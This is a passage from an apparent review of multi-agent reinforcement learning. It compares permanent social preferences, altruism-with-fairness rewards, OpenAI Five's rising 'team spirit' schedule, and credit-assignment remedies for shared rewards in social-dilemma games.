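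Raising s again would settle much of this. In Commons Harvest, the team could start with the groups that recovered at s = 0.29 and raise s through the same values to 1. With stages of the same length, this would take five stages, or 90 million moves per run, compared with 162 million for the nine stages on the way down. If the total at s = 0.46 stayed near 540 on the way up, compared with 208 on the way down, that would be a sign of hysteresis.

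To test whether a completed schedule works, the team would have to measure behaviour in a long final stage at s = 1. They would also have to keep training the original selfish groups for just as long, since those groups might improve without any sharing.

### Leaving social preferences in place

If cooperation would collapse at α = 0, a designer can keep α above 0. Many researchers give agents permanent social preferences, so that each agent's reward always depends partly on how the others are doing.

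In an influential early example, *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a preferred ratio between the others' average reward and its own, written as an angle. At 0° the preferred division gives everything to the agent itself, at 45° it is equal, and at 90° it gives everything to the others. The agent earns its ordinary reward minus a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual and preferred divisions.

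McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 A2C agents and drew five at random for each episode. They used a version of Clean Up and an apple game similar to Commons Harvest. In both games, agents could fire a beam that reduced the target's reward by 50 and the shooter's by 1. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | Apple game: total | Apple game: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
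|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Altruists earned far more in total than selfish agents, but most of the reward went to a few of them. Although each altruist's goal was for the others to have the apples, someone had to eat them, and a minority specialised in doing so. Mixed populations avoided much of this inequality because their members differed from the start. The team closely examined one mixed population from each game and found that agents with higher angles cleaned more of the river in one game and more often spared the last apple in a patch in the other.

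The experiment had no group with an ordinary team reward. Agents at 45° are the closest equivalent, but their social preference depends on how the reward is divided, not on its total, so equal shares of almost nothing satisfy it. The comparison may also favour altruists, because the researchers tested several penalty sizes and chose the one that worked best for populations at 90°.

### Altruism with fairness

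A team reward has the same weakness as altruism at 90°, because both make an agent indifferent to who gets the apples. Two research teams combined altruism with a concern for fairness and compared the result with a team reward.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of A2C agents. Each agent values its own future reward x and its partner's future reward y, when both are positive, at

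(0.3x^ρ + 0.7y^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ controls the concern for fairness. At ρ = 1 this is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favour equal divisions. With ρ = 0.2, the setting for Clean Up, 50 each is worth 50 to the agent, but 100 for itself and nothing for its partner is worth only about 0.2. Under a team reward, both outcomes are worth 50.

In ten runs of a difficult version of Clean Up, where cleaning failed half the time, pairs with this preference collected about 310 apples per episode, compared with about 180 for pairs with a team reward and about 120 for selfish pairs. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of the ten runs with the new preference. In every run with a team reward or selfish agents, one agent did the cleaning and the other ate most of the apples. Selfish pairs reach a similar outcome in Chicken.

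In the apple game, the figures were about 720, 580 and 490, but Wei and colleagues ran each method there with only one random seed. The selfish and team-reward pairs improved quickly, then declined as they learned to strip the map of apples.

Xu and colleagues, who mix the logarithms of the agents' payoffs, tested their method in Clean Up with seven agents. When all agents pursued the same objective, groups that maximised the sum of the logarithms ate about 120 apples per episode, while groups that maximised the ordinary sum ate about 40. In the latter groups, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the others cleaned or did nothing.

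Even with logarithms, groups did better when agents gave every other agent's payoff 0.7 times the weight of their own (an α of about 0.94) than under full altruism. At 0.2 times (an α of about 0.64), agents were less inclined to clean and the harvest was smaller. These results come from episodes of only 100 moves, and Xu and colleagues note that apples grew back too fast for seven agents to cause real scarcity.

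### Preferences based on guesses about others

Altruistic mixing requires knowing every agent's reward, which is often impossible outside a simulation, for instance among vehicles from competing manufacturers. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, removed this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the same predictor to what it observes of the others to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

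The team combined these estimates with several preferences. A benevolent agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. An inequity-averse agent loses when it is ahead of or behind the others. For comparison, the team also trained ordinary selfish PPO agents and agents that could see the others' actual rewards. The table gives averages over eight runs with seven agents.

| Agents | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: poorest agent | Commons Harvest: total | Commons Harvest: poorest agent |
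|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 313 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent, actual rewards | 2,609 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Benevolent, estimates | 1,953 | 34 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity-averse, actual rewards | 345 | 11 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity-averse, estimates | 1,006 | 100 | 271 | 0 |

The benevolent agents with access to actual rewards came closest to sharing a team reward, though none of these groups had an exact one. They produced far more than selfish agents in both games. In Clean Up, two of the seven agents earned nothing. In Commons Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the 657 apples, so the poorest agent was worse off than in a selfish group.

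Using estimated rewards instead of actual ones reduced the total reward but gave the poorest benevolent agents somewhat more. The estimates also entered the learning rule differently from the actual rewards, so the estimates alone may not explain this gain. When the team added estimates directly to a benevolent agent's reward in five-player Clean Up, the poorest agent again got nothing.

Some of the gain from a social preference may come from a change in the size of the reward. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues trained agents on a rescaled version of their own reward, with no information about anyone else. In Commons Harvest, these agents collected 302 apples, compared with 211 for ordinary selfish agents. Their poorest member earned 31, more than the poorest member under any social preference. A test of an altruism schedule would need the same control, because mixing rewards also changes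 their size and variability.

The team found a partial remedy for unequal burdens in a third game, Escape Room. Three of five agents must each lose 1 point to hold a door open, and the other two gain 10 each by leaving. Successful groups reached the best possible total of 17, but the same three agents held the door every time. The team then gave inequity-averse agents a running record of everyone's estimated rewards, which made further gains less valuable to agents that had been ahead. The lowest scorer went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining about 1.3. The total fell to about 13 because the agents shared the task without coordinating whose turn it was.

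### The cost of staying altruistic

With permanent preferences, cooperation does not have to last through a return to self-interest, which is the most doubtful step of an altruism schedule. But the resulting agents do not simply pursue their own payoffs, so the method cannot be used where self-interest is part of the task, as in the climate competition.

It also leaves the agents open to exploitation. In the Commons Harvest comparison, a selfish agent among six restrained ones earned more than it would have by showing restraint, and the cooperators had no response. Wei and colleagues note that their agents tended not to punish free riders. An aversion to earning less than others gives agents a reason to punish, but it can do more harm than the free riding. The total of −1,935 in the table came from inequity-averse agents firing beams at one another, with a penalty of 50 per hit.

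Exploitation matters less if one designer trains and runs all the agents. If the agents have different owners, each owner has a reason to give its own agent a lower altruism weight than the rest, which recreates the original dilemma among the owners.

A binding agreement to exchange rewards would offer some protection. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* suggests that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits. With seven nations and s = 0.29, a nation that overfished would keep only 29% of its profits and give the rest to the other six. The nations could remain entirely self-interested, but all of them would have to join, and the agreement would have to stay in force.

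## The opposite schedule in OpenAI Five

Agents on a real team can share their rewards permanently, so the designer only has to decide when sharing should start. OpenAI made this choice for OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the video game Dota 2 and beat the world champions in April 2019. It used the same reward formula as an altruism schedule but raised the weight on the group average during training. The weight started low because shared rewards make it harder for agents to learn early in training, which is a problem for any schedule that starts high.

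### Team spirit

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base. A copy of the same network controlled each of OpenAI Five's heroes, and the system trained with PPO against current and past versions of itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) calls the weight on the team's average reward "team spirit", or τ, which is the altruism weight α for a group of five.

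OpenAI's accounts give different values for τ, perhaps because they cover different training runs. OpenAI (2018) announced that τ rose from 0 to 1. A few weeks later, dfarhi (2018) wrote in *Dota Reward Function* that it rose from 0.2 to 0.97. Berner and colleagues report that it rose from 0.3 to 1 in the ten-month run that produced the winning version.

OpenAI later trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in two months. It kept τ at 0.3 for 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1, but stopped when Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Rerun's success shows that a team can become this good without ever training on a full team reward. It doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1, because Rerun also had the finished training environment from the start.

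Even at τ = 0, the heroes were not selfish in the usual sense, because each still received the full reward for winning and for destroying enemy buildings. Team spirit affected only the rewards for individual achievements, such as earning gold or staying alive.

### Which weight worked best

Berner and colleagues tested team spirit in an ablation, a set of training runs that differed only in τ. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating based on game results. On their scale, a random player scores 0, a hand-written program that can beat beginners scores about 105, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat the champions scores 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games.

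Below a rating of 125, the run with τ = 0 learned fastest. The runs with τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.5 soon overtook it, and the τ = 0.5 run reached ratings of 150 and 175 first. Berner and colleagues expected τ = 1 to be best later, because it matches the team's real objective, but the ablation covered only early training.

The runs lasted about a week and used an eighth of Rerun's batch size, the amount of experience behind each update. Four identical baseline runs differed by about 2 points, and the team lacked the resources to repeat every setting, so small differences between values of τ may be due to chance. The ablation also did not compare a rising τ with one fixed at 0.5.

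Rerun may even have raised τ too late. It kept τ at 0.3 up to a rating of about 210, although 0.5 had done better in the ablation from 150 onwards. Berner and colleagues describe the schedule as far from optimised. They had also tried drawing τ at random for each game and showing it to the agents, but soon stopped because it didn't seem to help.

### Why sharing slows learning

Berner and colleagues say they start low to reduce gradient variance. A policy-gradient learner estimates from experience which changes to its behaviour would raise its reward, and these estimates vary by chance. If a hero is also rewarded for what its four teammates do, it is harder to tell which of its own actions helped.

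A simple model, not taken from OpenAI's paper, illustrates how a team reward can slow learning. Suppose each of N agents has a better and a worse action, and choosing the better one raises its own reward by d without affecting anyone else. Each agent's reward also has independent noise with standard deviation σ. A selfish agent needs a number of trials proportional to (σ/d)² to tell the two actions apart. If each agent instead receives the team's average reward, the difference shrinks to d/N but the noise shrinks only to σ/√N, so the agent needs N times as many trials.

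At intermediate weights, the agent's own reward counts for s = 1 − α + α/N and each other reward for α/N. The number of trials, relative to a selfish agent, is then

1 + (N − 1)(α/N)²/s².

| α | 5 agents | 7 agents | 27 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| 0.8 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.43 |
| 0.97 | 4.00 | 5.05 | 8.72 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 27 |

Most of the increase in the number of trials an agent needs comes in the last few steps towards a full team reward. With seven agents and s = 0.29, the level at which Commons Harvest reliably recovered, an agent needs only twice as many trials as a selfish one. This may partly explain why partial sharing did better than a team reward in the seven-player games.

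In the model, learning takes only 2% more trials at τ = 0.3 than at τ = 0, which is too small a difference to explain why τ = 0 did better early in the ablation. But heroes on the same team often fight together, so their rewards probably rise and fall together, and averaging then removes less of the noise. If the noise were identical for all five heroes, learning would take 1.73 times as many trials at τ = 0.3 as at τ = 0, and 25 times as many at τ = 1.

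Sharing can also reduce noise, because a team reward cancels out gains and losses that merely pass between teammates. Rerun got worse when its heroes started using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies, where anyone can pick it up. The main run did not have this problem, and Berner and colleagues suspect this was because they added the item to that run only after τ had reached 1.

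The model's most important omission is actions that help others. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (2023) describes an environment where an agent earns nothing for visiting one place, but its visit lets agents collect a reward elsewhere. Only an agent with teammates can share in what others collect. Cleaning the river in Clean Up has a similar structure. Selfish practice may therefore be a poor way to learn to clean, even if it is the quickest way to learn to pick apples.

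### More agents, more experience

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a team reward can slow learning even when the algorithm is a good one. In their example, each of n agents has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learning algorithm sees only the average reward. That average can take only n + 1 values, so each trial reveals little about which agents chose correctly. Any algorithm that reliably gets close to the best result needs at least about 0.32n/ln(n + 1) trials in the worst case. If the algorithm could see each agent's own reward, trying each action once would be enough.

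For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, the bound is about 2,800 days. More generally, Bagnell and Ng show that with individual rewards, the number of trials needed can grow only logarithmically with n if each agent directly affects only a few neighbours and the agents explore enough.

Bagnell and Ng also trained policy-gradient learners to keep a network of computers running. The number of trials needed to learn grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents with a team reward, but stayed about the same with local rewards, even with more than 100 agents. However, they warn that learners using only local rewards may miss the best outcome for the group.

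*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves that the extra gradient variance due to other agents can grow in proportion to their number, and with the square of how much their exploratory actions change the expected reward. Untrained agents explore a lot and make large mistakes, so this noise is likely to be worst at the start of training.

### The cost to a falling schedule

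A falling schedule is most altruistic when the agents are least skilled. They may not find the best joint outcome before α starts to fall, leaving the later phase nothing good to preserve. This could have contributed to the schedule's failure in the climate experiment, though probably not by much in the two-country game, where the model gives a factor of only 2. With the 27 regions of RICE-N, the factor could be 27.

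Starting at a lower α would help, but large groups may need an α close to 1. With 27 countries, an α of 0.8 requires only 43% more trials than selfish learning. But in the simple climate game without negotiated offers, the same α would raise mitigation to only 4.4 times the selfish level, and the optimum is 27 times.

A designer could instead keep α high until the group's total payoff stops improving. That would avoid ending the altruistic phase at a fixed time, although a plateau can also mean that the agents are stuck.

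OpenAI Five's five heroes had a common final goal and shared more of their rewards as training went on. The case is therefore evidence about the drawbacks of sharing early, but not about whether cooperation would survive as altruism is withdrawn and agents become selfish.

### Lazy agents

A shared reward can also lead some agents to stop contributing, which researchers call the lazy agent problem. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how this can happen when one agent learns a useful strategy first. If its partner's experiments interfere with that strategy, the shared reward falls and the partner learns to do nothing. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) connects the problem to credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result.

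Inactivity is sometimes best for the group. In one test with an almost equal split of rewards, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that all seven agents would have earned more if one had followed a strategy learned by training alone while the other six waited in an empty corner. This arrangement could not last under a falling schedule, because idle agents earn nothing once they stop sharing in the active agent's reward.

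The problem also affects language models that learn to work together. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes methods that estimate how much one agent's message influenced later decisions, for example by generating alternative messages or preventing later steps from attending to the original. Training can then give more credit to agents whose messages had more influence.

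### Better credit and basic skills

Better credit assignment can make a shared reward easier to learn from without making the agents more selfish. A counterfactual baseline is the expected team reward averaged over one agent's possible actions, with the other agents' actions held fixed. Subtracting it from the expected reward for the action the agent took leaves the average direction of learning unchanged. Kuba and colleagues show that this reduces the noise from other agents but not from the agent's own exploration. They derived a baseline that minimises the total variance, and a practical version improved training on StarCraft and simulated robots.

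The same approach could help an altruism schedule, but the learners' predictions of future reward would have to adjust as α changes. The learners could predict each agent's own payoff separately and combine the predictions using the current α.

*COSAC* (2026) estimates counterfactual credit for teams whose members act in a fixed order. It gives each agent credit for both its direct contribution and its effect on the agents that follow, without training a separate network to predict rewards. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) uses a language model's judgements to turn an occasional team reward into frequent individual ones. In a rescue game, an agent received a penalty when it did nothing useful while its teammate made significant progress. These individual rewards are potential-based, so in principle they should not change the game's equilibria.

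Some teams learn well without individual credit. *s³* (2026) has eight teams attempt the same problem and gives every member of a team the same learning signal, based on whether the team did better or worse than average. This separates good teams from bad ones, but a member that contributes little to a successful team still gets credit. In earlier StarCraft experiments cited in *Avalon-M1*, PPO agents with a team reward and shared network parameters matched methods that assign individual credit. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), replacing individual rewards with a team reward did not hurt independent learners in Space Invaders. The harm from team rewards in the simple model therefore does not reliably predict their effect in every game.

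Another remedy is to teach basic skills first. *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control* (2026) trains one robot to approach, grip, lift and carry an object before pairing it with another robot. The robot doesn't have to cope with forces from a partner holding the same object until the last of six stages.

An altruism schedule could begin similarly. Agents would first practise alone, then α would rise to a high value and later fall to 0. Practising alone teaches agents skills without teaching them to exploit each other. In the seven-player games, groups of agents that had only played alone learned to cooperate under a team reward.

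### Recent work on mixed rewards

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare individual and shared rewards, or adjust the balance between them during training. In a resource-collection task, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) found that a fully shared reward gave the highest total. Individual rewards gave one of the lowest totals but a more equal distribution.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tests whether it matters how a fixed total reward is split between agents. In a cooking game, one agent supplies ingredients and the other cooks. When the cook placed an ingredient, it received 4.5 and the supplier received 1.5, the split that α = 0.5 would give. In a control experiment, the cook received all 6. Giving the cook all the reward could be a poor starting point for training, because the supplier has less reason to learn a job that the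 cook depends on.

*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) adjusted the weights on several social preferences during training in Harvest and Cleanup. It used population-based training, which tries different settings in parallel and builds on those that work best. The group's total reward was significantly higher than with any single preference. The gain could have come from combining preferences, changing their weights over time, or both.

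*Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) changes the balance between individual and collective goals whenever they conflict. The method calculates a learning direction for each goal and adjusts the update so that, in theory, neither goal gets worse. In tests on social dilemmas, it achieved a higher total reward than the comparison methods while keeping individual rewards fair. Because the collective goal remains part of the update throughout training, these agents never have to sustain cooperation through self-interest alone.
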